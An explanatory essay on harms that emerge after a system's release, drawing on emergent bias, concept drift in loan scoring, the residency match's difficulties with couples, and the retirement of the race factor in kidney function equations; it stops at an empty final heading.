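# Harms that emerge after release, when AI systems meet new uses and changing norms

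## What it means for harm to emerge after release

Emergent harm is harm that was not visible or not present when a computer system was designed and tested, and appears only once the system is in use. Makers usually test a system against its intended purpose, the use they designed and documented it for. After release, people find other uses for it, a different population starts using it, or the public comes to object to something that few people minded before. Any of these changes can lead a system that passed its tests to harm people.

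Much of the vocabulary for the subject comes from *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. They called a system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favour of others, and they sorted bias into three kinds by its origin. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020) restate these in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes older than the system, and mostly enters unintentionally. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools, or from forcing human matters into numbers and categories. Emergent bias arises in use, typically some time after the designers have finished.

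Friedman and Nissenbaum traced emergent bias partly to new knowledge in society that a system's design does not or cannot incorporate. Their example was a medical advice program for AIDS patients that had no way to incorporate new discoveries about treatment. They also traced it to a mismatch between the intended users and the actual ones. The two groups may differ in expertise, as when a bank installs a cash machine with long written instructions in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read. They may also differ in values, as when a school gives mathematics software designed as a competitive game to pupils whose culture prizes cooperation.

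Friedman and Nissenbaum's airline example shows how a fair rule can become unfair without being changed. Travel agents in the 1980s and 1990s booked through computer systems that listed flights in ranked order, and about 90 percent of the time they chose a flight from the first screen. Friedman and Nissenbaum imagined a ranking rule that favours journeys on a single carrier over journeys with a change of carrier. The rule is fair to a group of airlines that all fly domestic routes. Then the operator opens the system to international airlines. A foreign airline with no flights inside the country needs a domestic partner for the first leg, so most of its journeys include a change of carrier and drop down the list. An inspector who read the code at launch would have found no unfairness because there was none yet. Something similar happened to the algorithm that assigns new American doctors to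 hospitals, once couples began to apply together.

In the airline example, the system stays the same while its surroundings change. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) added a case that the 1996 paper had not discussed at length, in which the system itself changes its surroundings. It describes emergent bias as the product of a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the behaviour or data that later shape its outputs. Its main illustration is predictive policing. Police use past arrest records to decide where to patrol, then add the arrests they make there to the records, so surveillance of a neighbourhood can keep rising whatever its true crime rate. The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and it takes the policing result from earlier work. The problem with data also arises in other settings, such as lending,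 where a lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

### Three ways for a loan score to go out of date

Statisticians describe a changing world in terms that a loan score can illustrate. Let *x* stand for what a lender knows about an applicant: income, debts, age, credit history. Let *y* stand for the answer the score should give, which for now is whether the applicant will repay. Then p(*x*) is how common each sort of applicant is, and p(*y*|*x*) is the probability of repayment for an applicant of a given description. Together they make up the whole pattern in the lender's records:

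p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) × p(*y*|*x*)

A lender that fits a score to past records assumes that this pattern will hold. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) defines drift as any change in the joint probability on the left, which can come from a change in either factor on the right or in both. A broader term is distribution shift, which means a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it encounters in use. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) notes that practitioners disagree about how to define the narrower terms.

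Suppose the lender starts advertising to students. The mix of applicants, p(*x*), becomes younger, while a 20-year-old with a given income and debts is exactly as likely to repay as before. Specialists call this virtual drift, and it matters to anyone concerned with harm. If the old records held few 20-year-olds, the score may have been wrong about them from the start, and an error that used to affect one applicant in 200 may now affect one in five. Even so, *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) notes that virtual drift usually attracts little interest, because the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed.

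In a recession, by contrast, applicants look the same on paper, but people who would have repaid last year now lose their jobs and default. This change in p(*y*|*x*) is usually called real drift. It is harder to detect because, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) explains, detecting it typically takes labels (the recorded right answers), whereas a change in p(*x*) can show up without them. The lender can compare this month's ages and incomes with last year's on the day the forms arrive, but it learns about defaults months or years later. The 2021 survey includes a small experiment on such delays, with 100,000 artificial records and three abrupt changes in the rule that links inputs to answers. When the right answers arrived late, the predictor spent longer stretches below 50 percent accuracy, which is what guessing would have scored.

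In the remaining kind of change, the applicants and their behaviour stay the same, but people revise what counts as a right answer, so the stored labels go out of date. Suppose *y* is now an experienced loan officer's decision to approve or refuse, and the lender trains its score to imitate those decisions. Until the 1970s, American mortgage lenders commonly discounted the wife's income when a couple applied together, as Bartscher (2020) recounts in *It Takes Two to Borrow*. Some banks also discounted women's wages by as much as 50 percent when setting their credit card limits, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Forty Years Ago, Women Had a Hard Time Getting Credit Cards* (2014). Congress then revised the standard by passing the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1974) to make credit available to all creditworthy customers "without regard to sex or marital status".

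Take an imaginary couple in which the husband earned $10,000 a year and the wife $8,000, and a lender that required $15,000 for the loan they wanted. An officer who counted half of the wife's wage arrived at $14,000 and refused. Under the new standard the same file comes to $18,000 and the right answer is to approve. Not a digit in the record has changed. Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, calls this a rule-induced concept shift and writes it as a replacement of one labelling rule, Q<sub>t</sub>, by another, Q<sub>t+1</sub>. The affected records are those for which the two rules disagree:

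Q<sub>t</sub>(*z*) ≠ Q<sub>t+1</sub>(*z*)

where *z* is everything on file about a case. That may be a small part of the archive. If a bank used to flag transactions above 5,000 as suspicious and now flags those above 3,000, only the ones in between get a new label.

A change of standard is also formally a change in p(*y*|*x*), since the same *x* now goes with a different *y*. In a recession, borrowers miss payments, and the lender's records accumulate evidence against the score. After a change of standard, however, an old file keeps the label "refuse" until someone rereads and corrects it.

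For the same reason, checking accuracy against old labels cannot reveal the problem. Accuracy is the share of test records on which the system's output matches the stored label. If officers assigned those labels under the old standard, no change in the standard can affect the result. Suppose the lender tests the score on 10,000 old applications and it matches the officers' decisions on 97 percent, but the new standard would reverse 1,200 of those decisions. The score still tests at 97 percent, although its agreement with the new standard is between 85 and 91 percent, depending on how many of its old errors fall among the reversed decisions. A replacement that followed the new standard perfectly would test at only 88 percent, so a lender that chose by test result would keep the old score. Collecting fresh decisions helps only if the officers who make them have adopted the new standard.

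Measuring a score against actual repayment does not help either. Marital status might well improve a forecast of who repays, and a score that used it could have been right about borrowers throughout the 1970s. It would still have been unlawful after the Act, because the objection was to what lenders took into account, not to how accurate their forecasts were.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on how people label data for machine learning, uses the term "snapshot fallacy" for treating labels as permanent facts. It reports that taggers labelled images for race and weight more often during periods of social unrest, and that those labels stayed in the datasets indefinitely. It recommends that dataset makers keep dated versions of labels and renegotiate them from time to time with the communities concerned. The review argues a strong position throughout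 and bases this point on a handful of the papers it covers, but the reasoning does not depend on their number.

Updating a model to follow a new rule can be quick once someone has written the rule down. On Lamaakal's benchmark, a method that traces which records a revision affects reprocessed 14.7 percent of the archive and took 179 seconds on average, against 993 seconds for relabelling everything and retraining. Those experiments used explicit revisions, however, and the Act of 1974 gave lenders something fairly close to one, with a text and a date. Most norms, the shared moral, legal or professional standards by which people judge what a system does, change without either. In *Understanding value change*, the philosopher van de Poel (2022) lists several ways this can happen: a new value appears, an old one takes on another meaning, its importance relative to others shifts, or more people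 come to hold it. Some scholars he cites expect cultural values to take 50 to 100 years to change, or to change mainly as one generation replaces another, while others have measured shifts after terrorist attacks, the financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. He also describes "pluralistic ignorance", in which people keep following a norm that most of them privately reject, because each believes the others support it. A developer who inferred the norm from behaviour would then be slow to learn that most people no longer supported it.

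### Foresight and control

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why deliberate action so often has results that nobody planned. He gave five reasons. People lack the knowledge to predict the results, and often could not get it in time. They make errors, commonly by assuming that what worked before will work again. They want the immediate result so much that they do not consider later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may feel bound by their basic values to act regardless of the consequences. And a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes, which makes the prediction wrong. Merton warned against assuming that unanticipated consequences are always bad. This applies to computer systems too, since people also find good uses for them that no designer thought of.

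David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still redirect it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains why this knowledge comes late. An early technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people build it into products, use it at scale and arrange social and economic life around it.

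Software is often hard to correct after release, even though a company can update the code overnight, because other decisions have come to depend on it. By the time a lender discovers that its scoring model is unfair, it may have let go the officers who used to judge applications by hand and sold loans to investors who rely on the score. Those arrangements take years to undo, even though the model can be retrained in minutes.

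Collingridge proposed ways to keep technology controllable despite his dilemma: keep several technical options open, choose designs whose mistakes are easy to correct, prefer systems that still perform tolerably after an error, and favour many small units over a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma but pass over most of these proposals. Van de Poel similarly suggests that where developers cannot predict how values will change, they can monitor a technology's consequences and make it easier to adjust. For the lender, that might mean keeping some officers who can decide without the score, and storing the old files in a form that someone can relabel.

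### Four situations that are easy to confuse

The phrase "unintended consequences" covers events that have little in common. Sometimes nobody foresaw how a system would be used, as when a landlord starts buying a lender's scores to choose tenants. It is hard to blame anyone for the first few tenants turned away, and it is more useful to ask how soon the lender finds out.

The case is different if somebody foresaw the use and the company went ahead anyway. Suppose an analyst wrote a memo before launch warning that landlords would want the scores, and managers set it aside because the launch date was close. Merton's immediacy of interest describes those managers well. The rejected tenant can't tell the two cases apart, because the difference is in the company's internal records, which may come out only through a lawsuit or a leak.

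In deliberate misuse, someone knowingly breaks the rules, such as a broker who works out which fields raise a score and falsifies them for clients. Companies and police treat this as a security problem and respond with access controls, fraud detection and prosecution. These measures would not have stopped the landlord, who broke no rules.

Finally, norms may change while the use stays the same. A mortgage score built in 1970 to imitate loan officers would have done the same job for the same lender and purpose in 1976, but by then the country had decided that the job was wrong. Whether harm "emerges" in such a case is open to argument. Wives whose wages did not fully count were losing out in 1965 too, and women documented credit card discrimination at hearings before the Act passed. Van de Poel separates why people's values changed from whether the change was an improvement. If the old practice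 was wrong all along, only recognition of the harm and the power to make lenders stop emerged in the 1970s. A purely legal view would date the wrong from the Act. On either view, a designer in 1970 who tested the score against the officers' decisions would have found it satisfactory.

A case can also move from one of these situations to another. Once tenants have complained to the lender, it can no longer use the excuse that it did not foresee landlords using the system. If it changes nothing, it is now ignoring a use it had previously failed to foresee. When this shift happens depends on what the lender measures after launch.

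### Measuring a system in use

Such measurement is called post-deployment monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system goes into at least partial operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and gathering information. It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operational (whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure), human factors (how people and the system interact, including transparency and the quality of outputs), security (attacks and misuse), compliance (laws, regulations and standards) and large-scale impacts (wide downstream effects on human flourishing).

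For the loan score, functionality monitoring would detect the arrival of the students and, after a delay, the recession. Security monitoring might catch the broker. A revised standard is harder to categorize. It belongs under compliance once a legislature makes it law, and until then the closest category is large-scale impacts. But Rao and colleagues limit their report to measurements of a system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes indicators of society at large. A lender that monitored its score in the first five categories in 1972 could have found no problem with a practice that became illegal two years later.

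## The residency match when couples began to apply

After medical school, new doctors in the United States enter a residency, several years of paid training in a hospital. Most find one through the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), a clearinghouse that has used an algorithm since the early 1950s. After interviews, each applicant sends the NRMP a ranked list of acceptable training programs, each program sends a ranked list of applicants, and the algorithm uses the lists to assign applicants to programs. In 2026, 48,050 applicants submitted lists for 44,344 places, according to the NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026).

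Hospitals accepted this arrangement because ordinary hiring had broken down. Roth (1984), in *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents*, describes how hospitals competed by hiring a little earlier each year, until by 1944 they were signing students two years before the job began. Medical schools ended the race by agreeing to withhold transcripts and references until a fixed date. Students then began to delay answering offers in the hope of a better one from a waiting list, and hospitals shortened the time students had to decide. The agreed period was ten days in 1945, but by 1949 hospitals could send offers by telegram at 12:01 a.m. and demand an immediate answer. In 1950 the medical associations tested a central matching procedure, and students noticed that it penalized anyone whose first choice was a hospital unlikely to take them. The organizers replaced the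 algorithm before the first real match, for 1951–52.

The replacement lasted because its results were stable. A matching is stable if everyone finds their assignment acceptable and no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to their assignments. Such a pair, which economists say "blocks" the matching, would have a reason to ignore the clearinghouse and make their own deal. Roth showed that the 1951 algorithm is equivalent to deferred acceptance, a procedure that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962 without knowing about the doctors' clearinghouse.

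In deferred acceptance, either side can make the offers, but the process is easiest to follow when applicants do. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara apply to three hospitals with one place each. Ana and Ben both rank City Hospital first, and Cara ranks Lake Hospital first. City prefers Ben, so it holds his application and rejects Ana's. Ana then applies to Lake, her second choice. Lake has been holding Cara's application but prefers Ana, so it rejects Cara. Cara applies to City, which rejects her because it prefers Ben, and then to Hill Hospital, which has no other applicant and holds her application. No one has any applications left to make, so each hospital hires the applicant it is holding.

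Cara would rather be at Lake, but Lake rejected her only because it preferred another applicant. A hospital drops an application it is holding only for one it prefers, so it never has reason to regret a rejection. This makes the result stable, but the stability depends on applicants never withdrawing an application that a hospital is holding.

### Two jobs in one city

A single applicant has no reason to withdraw, but a married applicant may have one if the hospital holding their partner's application rejects it and the couple must look in another city. This hardly mattered in the 1950s, because almost all medical graduates were men and few graduates were married to each other. *Matching with Couples* (Kojima, Pathak and Roth, 2013) reports that women made up 8 percent of graduates in 1967–68, 21 percent ten years later and 49 percent by 2008–09. By the 1970s, marriages between graduates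 of the same year were no longer unusual.

Under the NRMP's procedure for couples, each couple named one partner as the "leading member", and each partner submitted a separate list. The algorithm placed the leading member as if that person were single, then looked for a post for the other partner in the same area. Roth's example is a couple whose first choice is two particular jobs in Boston and whose second choice is two particular jobs in New York. The leading member gets the Boston job they wanted, but the partner's preferred Boston job goes to someone else, so the partner gets a poor one nearby. The couple would much rather have the two New York jobs, and the New York hospitals may prefer the couple to the doctors the match sent them. If so, the couple and the two hospitals together block the matching.

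The rule kept the couple in one city, as its designers intended. But with two separate lists, the couple could not state that they wanted either both Boston jobs or both New York jobs. Friedman and Nissenbaum classified the case as emergent bias. The algorithm had treated applicants the same way since 1951, but this became unfair to couples, who had rarely applied when its designers wrote it.

### Couples leave the match

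The failure became visible because couples stopped using the system. Roth reports that more than 95 percent of eligible students and hospitals took part in the early years, and that participation stayed about that high until it began to fall in the early 1970s. Kojima and colleagues write that significant numbers of couples began looking for jobs outside the clearinghouse in the 1970s.

Inspecting the match's own results would have been less informative. Roth and Peranson (1999), in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, write that the NRMP had found a stable matching every year since at least the mid-1970s, including years when couples were leaving. The results could count as stable in those years because stability is checked against the lists on file. Before 1983 those lists contained no pairs of jobs, so a check could not have revealed that a couple sent to Boston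 would have preferred New York. The owner of the loan score in the previous section faced the same limitation when testing it against old decisions.

Participation was informative because it was voluntary. Roth points out that people assigned to an unstable outcome have a reason to go outside the system, but that an observer can expect to see this only where they are free to leave. A borrower whose score is the same at every bank cannot leave, so a lender that watched for departures would see none. Falling participation was also a crude and slow signal. It might have had several causes, so somebody still had to ask the missing applicants why they had gone, and about a decade passed between the first decline and the NRMP's main remedy.

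The NRMP adopted that remedy in the 1983 match, when it began to let couples rank pairs of jobs. A couple could put two Boston jobs on the first line of their list and two New York jobs on the second, and the algorithm would consider each line as a whole. Couples still apply this way. Under the current rules, set out in the NRMP's *Couples in the Match*, each partner can submit up to 300 ranks, and a code lets a couple include a line that gives only one of them a job. The NRMP advises putting such lines at the bottom.

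### A market with no stable matching

Joint lists let couples state what they wanted, but they also made it possible for no stable matching to exist. Roth proved this in 1984. Kojima and colleagues give a smaller example with only three doctors, adapted from the economists Bettina Klaus and Flip Klijn. Hospitals H1 and H2 have one place each. A couple, C1 and C2, will accept only C1 at H1 and C2 at H2. A single applicant, S, prefers H1 to H2 but would take either. H1 prefers C1 to S, and H2 prefers S to C2.

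The couple refuses any assignment that employs just one of them, or that puts them the other way round, which leaves four to check:

| Assignment | What upsets it |
|---|---|
| C1 at H1, C2 at H2, S without a job | S wants H2, and H2 prefers S to C2 |
| S at H1, the couple without jobs | The couple wants both hospitals; H1 prefers C1 to S, and H2 has an empty place |
| S at H2, the couple without jobs | S prefers H1, which has an empty place |
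| Nobody has a job | S wants H1, which has an empty place |

If a clearinghouse tried to repair each problem as it arose, it would repeat the same steps endlessly. Suppose S is at H1 and H2 has an empty place. When the couple, C1 and C2, applies, H1 replaces S with C1, and H2 takes C2. S then applies to H2 and displaces C2. C1 will not work at H1 without C2 at H2, so C1 withdraws. H1 now has an empty place and wants S back, so S returns, which restores the original assignment.

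The problem arises because the couple insists on both jobs or neither. If they would settle for one job, preferably C1's, then matching C1 to H1 and S to H2 would be stable, although C2 would have no job. Klaus and Klijn proved that a stable matching always exists if, roughly, a better job for either partner always leaves the couple better off. Real couples' preferences seldom meet this condition, because a better job for one partner doesn't leave the couple better off if it is in Los Angeles and the other's job is in Boston. Kojima and colleagues checked the lists of 167 couples who applied for psychology internships through a similar clearinghouse between 1999 and 2007, and only one couple's list met the condition.

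It can also be hard to tell whether a particular market has a stable matching. The computer scientist Eytan Ronn proved in 1990 that the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case in a reasonable time. So a clearinghouse that accepts joint lists has to use a procedure that might fail, and learn from experience how often it does.

### The redesign of the 1990s

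In 1995 students lost confidence in the match for a different reason. The algorithm still mostly had hospitals make the offers, and deferred acceptance favours the side that makes them. Student groups and Public Citizen, a consumer organization, wanted the NRMP to change the algorithm or give applicants better advice about it, and medical school advisers reported that students were discussing how to game their lists. That autumn the NRMP's board commissioned a new algorithm from Roth. He worked on it with Elliott Peranson, whose company ran similar matches.

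In their design, applicants make the offers. The algorithm starts with every job vacant and adds applicants one at a time. Each applicant goes down their list until a program accepts them, and anyone they displace continues down their own list. When a member of a couple loses a place, the algorithm also withdraws the partner and adds the partner's former program to a waiting stack. The couple then moves down its joint list. Once no applicant is waiting, the algorithm takes a program from the stack and lets applicants apply again if they might prefer it to their current place and it would prefer them to someone it has accepted or to a vacancy. This deals with the regret that couples cause, since the program gets another chance at people it turned away. A loop detector checks for the kind of circle in the worked example.

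No theorem guaranteed that this would work, so Roth and Peranson ran versions of it on the real lists from 1993, 1994 and 1995, when about 4 percent of applicants were in couples. They varied whether couples entered first, last or mixed in with single applicants, along with other details of the order. Every run produced a stable matching. In two-thirds of the runs, the result matched the baseline exactly. The largest difference affected 12 of 22,937 applicants, after one couple got a worse result and set off a chain of displacements. The algorithm ran into the fewest loops when couples entered last, so they chose that order.

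They also compared the new algorithm with the old one on the lists from 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. Out of about 111,000 applicants over the five years, 91 would have received a different job, and 65 of those would have preferred the new result. Roth and Peranson explained that the difference was small because applicants can interview at only a few hospitals and list only those, so few alternative stable matchings exist. They also warned against treating a rare effect as trivial, since it could decide whether an affected applicant lived in Seattle or Miami. The comparison was limited because it used lists written for the old algorithm and could not include couples who had stayed away. The board adopted the new design in May 1997 and first used it in March 1998.

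Klaus, Klijn and Massó (2005) showed in *Some Things Couples Always Wanted to Know about Stable Matchings* that the redesigned algorithm can miss a stable matching even when couples' preferences meet the condition that guarantees one exists. *Early vs Single Match in the Transition to Residency* reran the algorithm on lists from 2014 to 2021 and did not quite reproduce the official results. It attributes the gap to arbitrary choices about the order in which couples enter.

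### Why the match rarely fails

Three doctors can be enough to rule out a stable matching, yet surprisingly, a match with hundreds of couples kept finding one. Kojima and colleagues explain this by the size of the market. In their model, there are *n* hospitals and doctors' preferences are random. The number of couples grows more slowly than the square root of *n*, no doctor's list grows faster than the logarithm of *n*, and no hospital is vastly more popular than another. Under these conditions, the probability that a stable matching exists approaches 1 as *n* grows.

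The proof places the single doctors first, then the couples, and then the single doctors whom the couples displaced. In a large market, two couples are unlikely to want the same hospitals. Many hospitals also still have vacancies, even if doctors outnumber positions, because each doctor ranks few hospitals. A displaced doctor will probably reach a vacancy before reaching a hospital where a member of a couple is working, in which case the circle never begins. In the psychology match, which had 19 couples and about 3,000 single applicants in an average year, Kojima and colleagues found a stable matching in all nine years they examined. Because of the couples, about 63 single applicants a year missed out on a job they would have preferred.

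The residency match has many more couples than the square root of the number of single doctors. In *Matching with Couples Revisited*, Ashlagi, Braverman and Hassidim (2010) put the 2010 figures at about 800 couples and 16,000 single doctors, and the square root of 16,000 is about 126. A theorem about growth can't establish what will happen in a single year, but they considered the NRMP's success unexplained. They proved that a stable matching very probably exists even if the number of couples grows almost as fast as the market. Their procedure also adds couples one at a time, but when a new couple displaces an earlier one, it starts again with the new couple ahead in the order. But if the number of couples grows in proportion to the market, the probability that no stable matching exists need not approach zero as the market grows.

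The number of couples in the match has grown too fast for either reassuring theorem to apply. It rose from 347 in 1987 to 1,258 in 2026, according to NRMP's *Advance Data Tables for the 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026), a 3.6-fold increase, while the number of applicants grew about 2.4-fold. But the probability of failure can still be small even if it never reaches zero, and in simulations Ashlagi and colleagues found that failures became rarer as the share of couples fell. Kojima and colleagues simulated a market about the size of the NRMP's, with 600 couples and 26,000 places, and found a stable matching roughly 95 percent of the time. The real match has done better. Ashlagi and colleagues reported in 2010 that the redesigned algorithm had found a stable matching every year, which is stronger evidence than either theorem that the arrangement works.

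In 2026 the match rate for people in couples was 93.0 percent, close to the 93.5 percent for all final-year students at American MD-granting schools. NRMP counts individuals in this rate. Both partners found a place in 1,113 couples, only one did in 114, and neither did in 31. The rate has stayed between 90 and 96 percent since 1987, so applying as a couple does not seem to make people much more likely to end up without a job. The rate doesn't measure whether they got jobs they wanted, or in the same place. In the much smaller psychology match, APPIC (2026), the association that runs it, reported that all 16 couples found two internships. Three of those couples were more than 1,000 miles apart.

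### The complaint about rural hospitals

The match had critics besides couples. In 1981 Sudarshan and Zisook wrote that about 100 hospitals filled every residency place while more than 100 others received no applications, and that rural and inner-city areas were short of doctors. They feared that an algorithm more favourable to students would make the shortage worse.

Roth proved that when nobody is indifferent between two options and no couples are involved, every stable matching fills the same places and employs the same applicants. Hospitals fill at least as many places in the stable matching that is best for them as in the one that is best for applicants, and at least as many applicants find jobs in the second as in the first. Each filled place is one employed applicant, so the totals must be equal. A hospital with unfilled places in one stable matching therefore has unfilled places in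 all of them. Couples weaken the result slightly. When Roth and Peranson switched algorithms on the old lists, the number of applicants with jobs changed in two of the five years, by one each time.

Friedman and Nissenbaum did not count the rural hospitals' disadvantage as bias, although it was systematic. Their definition also requires unfairness, and the algorithm treated a rural hospital's list like any other. Few applicants wanted to work there. The couples' jobs, by contrast, depended on a form with no space for what they wanted, and the NRMP could change the form. A shortage of doctors is still serious for rural patients. No stable matching could relieve it, but higher pay or training more students from rural areas might.

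## The race adjustment in kidney function tests

The standard American test of kidney function became unacceptable even though its patients and its arithmetic stayed much the same, unlike the residency match, which became unfair to couples because its applicants changed. For about two decades, laboratories multiplied the test result by a fixed factor if the patient was Black. Clinical guidelines recommended this as a correction that made the test more accurate. In 2021 the main professional bodies told every laboratory in the country to stop.

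### Estimating filtration from a blood sample

The test estimates the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute. A healthy adult under 60 normally has a rate above 90 millilitres per minute. Patients whose rate falls below 15 eventually need dialysis or a transplant. Doctors can measure the rate by infusing a substance into the blood and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, but this is slow, costly and invasive. So laboratories usually estimate the rate (eGFR) from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. The more creatinine in the blood, the less the kidneys are probably filtering.

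The level also depends on how much creatinine the body makes. A muscular young man makes more than a frail old woman, so the same level suggests better kidneys in him than in her. The equations therefore include age and sex. NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, a US government page, still lists the one that a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published in 2009. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it is:

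eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)<sup>−1.209</sup> × 0.993<sup>age</sup>

For a woman, 0.7 replaces 0.9 and the laboratory multiplies the result by 1.018. For a Black patient of either sex, it also multiplied the result by 1.159.

The race factor dates from 1999, when researchers used data from a kidney disease trial to build the first widely used equation. They fitted it to 1,070 patients and tested it on another 558, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023). Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than white participants of the same age and sex whose kidneys filtered at the same measured rate. The researchers corrected for this with a multiplier of 1.180 in their original version and 1.212 in the simpler version that laboratories adopted. In the larger 2009 dataset, Black participants' measured filtration averaged 15.9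 percent higher at the same creatinine level, age and sex, so the multiplier based on that data was 1.159.

The 1999 researchers attributed the difference to Black people having more muscle on average. According to Mohottige and colleagues, the studies that the 1999 researchers cited had unrepresentative samples and no validated way of measuring muscle. Trial staff had also assigned ethnicity by skin colour. Even so, nephrologists (kidney specialists) believed at the time that the equation had advanced equity. The formula they had used since 1976, Cockcroft-Gault, was based on data from 249 Canadian men in hospital, whose race was not described. The 1999 equation included Black patients and later proved more accurate than Cockcroft-Gault in a study of Black Americans.

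### A result of 17.5 or 20.3

In the United States, an adult on the kidney transplant list starts to build up waiting time when their filtration rate is 20 or lower, or when they begin dialysis (Poff, 2022, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate*). Candidates with more waiting time generally get a kidney sooner. The average wait is three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

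For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.78, the 2009 equation estimates kidney function at 17.5, below the threshold of 20 at which transplant waiting time starts. If his records say he is Black, the laboratory multiplies that figure by 1.159 and reports 20.3, so his waiting time does not start until the unadjusted figure falls to 17.3. If he loses three points a year, his adjusted result reaches the threshold 11 months after his unadjusted one, or 14 months after with the older factor of 1.212. *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation*, in DocWire News, describes research that found a median potential delay of half a year among real patients.

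Whether the man lost time he deserved depends on which figure was closer to his real filtration rate. If that rate was 20.3, the adjusted result was right. Only a direct measurement could show his real rate, and few patients had one.

### How the correction lost its support

Any reader in 1999 could have seen that the muscle studies were weak, but the first successful campaigns against the race adjustment came almost twenty years later. Many of the campaigners were students and trainees. Darshali Vyas, a resident physician in Boston, described in ACP Hospitalist (2021) how she had learned in class that race is a social construct with no genetic basis, then found it among the inputs to many clinical tools in the hospital. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped the adjustment in 2017, and other hospitals followed.

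In August 2020, during a summer of national protest over racism, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020), a review of clinical tools that adjust for race. It covered the kidney equations and calculators for heart failure and for vaginal birth after a caesarean. Vyas and colleagues wanted clinicians to ask whether each correction was likely to relieve inequities or make them worse. A correction could pass this test and fail a test of accuracy, or the reverse. The following month, three senators and a member of the House of Representatives asked a federal health agency to review race-based algorithms.

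Nephrologists were divided. Andrew Levey, who had led the work on the 1999 and 2009 equations, and his coauthors argued in 2020 for "a more cautious approach" that would keep the estimates accurate and avoid disadvantaging any racial group. They suggested telling patients that the equations used race and accommodating those who did not want to identify themselves by race. Nwamaka Eneanya, a nephrologist who wanted the factor removed, told MDedge that nobody had designed it to oppress patients, but that "no one ever thought about the repercussions of using race."

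In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, lists the six things the task force weighed: the availability of laboratory tests, ease of implementation, the diversity of the populations behind each equation, performance against measured filtration, consequences for care and research, and patient-centredness. After ten months the task force recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt a new CKD-EPI creatinine equation, which was fitted without race. For the 50-year-old man above, the 2021 equation gives 18.6 whatever his race.

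### New knowledge and a new norm

Some of the evidence against the factor had accumulated since 1999. If Black people everywhere shared a trait that raised their creatinine, the factor should have worked abroad. Mohottige and colleagues cite studies from South Africa and Ghana, and of people of African descent in Europe, in which it performed poorly, often overestimating kidney function.

In American data, however, the difference in creatinine remained. The meta-analysis *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes work by Hsu and colleagues, who found that leaving race out of creatinine equations made them less accurate, even after they accounted for other influences on creatinine. The CKD-EPI group got a similar result when it compared its equations with measured filtration in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black.

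| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, other participants | Share within 30 percent of the measured rate (Black / other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% / 89.5% |
| 2009, with the factor left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% / 89.5% |
| 2021, creatinine | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% / 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% / 90.8% |

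An equation without race fits a single curve to everyone, so at any given creatinine level it underestimates the average filtration rate of the Black participants and overestimates that of the others. For Black participants, the typical error of the 2021 creatinine equation was about as large as before, but the equation now underestimated kidney function instead of overestimating it. The difference in error between the two groups grew from 3.2 to about 7.6 points.

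The task force did not choose a creatinine test that was more accurate when checked against measured filtration, the ground truth here. Its decision makes sense only if the norm had changed. Part of the new norm was that a social category did not belong in the calculation. The two societies had declared in March 2021 that "race is a social, not a biological, construct". Another part concerned which errors matter most. Black Americans develop kidney failure at two to four times the rate of white Americans, and an estimate that is too high can delay their care, while one that is too low tends to bring it forward. The new evidence showed that the old factor was cruder than its users had thought and removed the biological explanation for it. That evidence could have led to a smaller or better-designed adjustment, but the profession decided to have none.

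The mortgage lender's old files had gone out of date because people revised the right answers, but the right answers for the kidney test did not change. A laboratory that checked the 2009 equation against them every year would still have found no reason to remove race.

### Objections to the new equation

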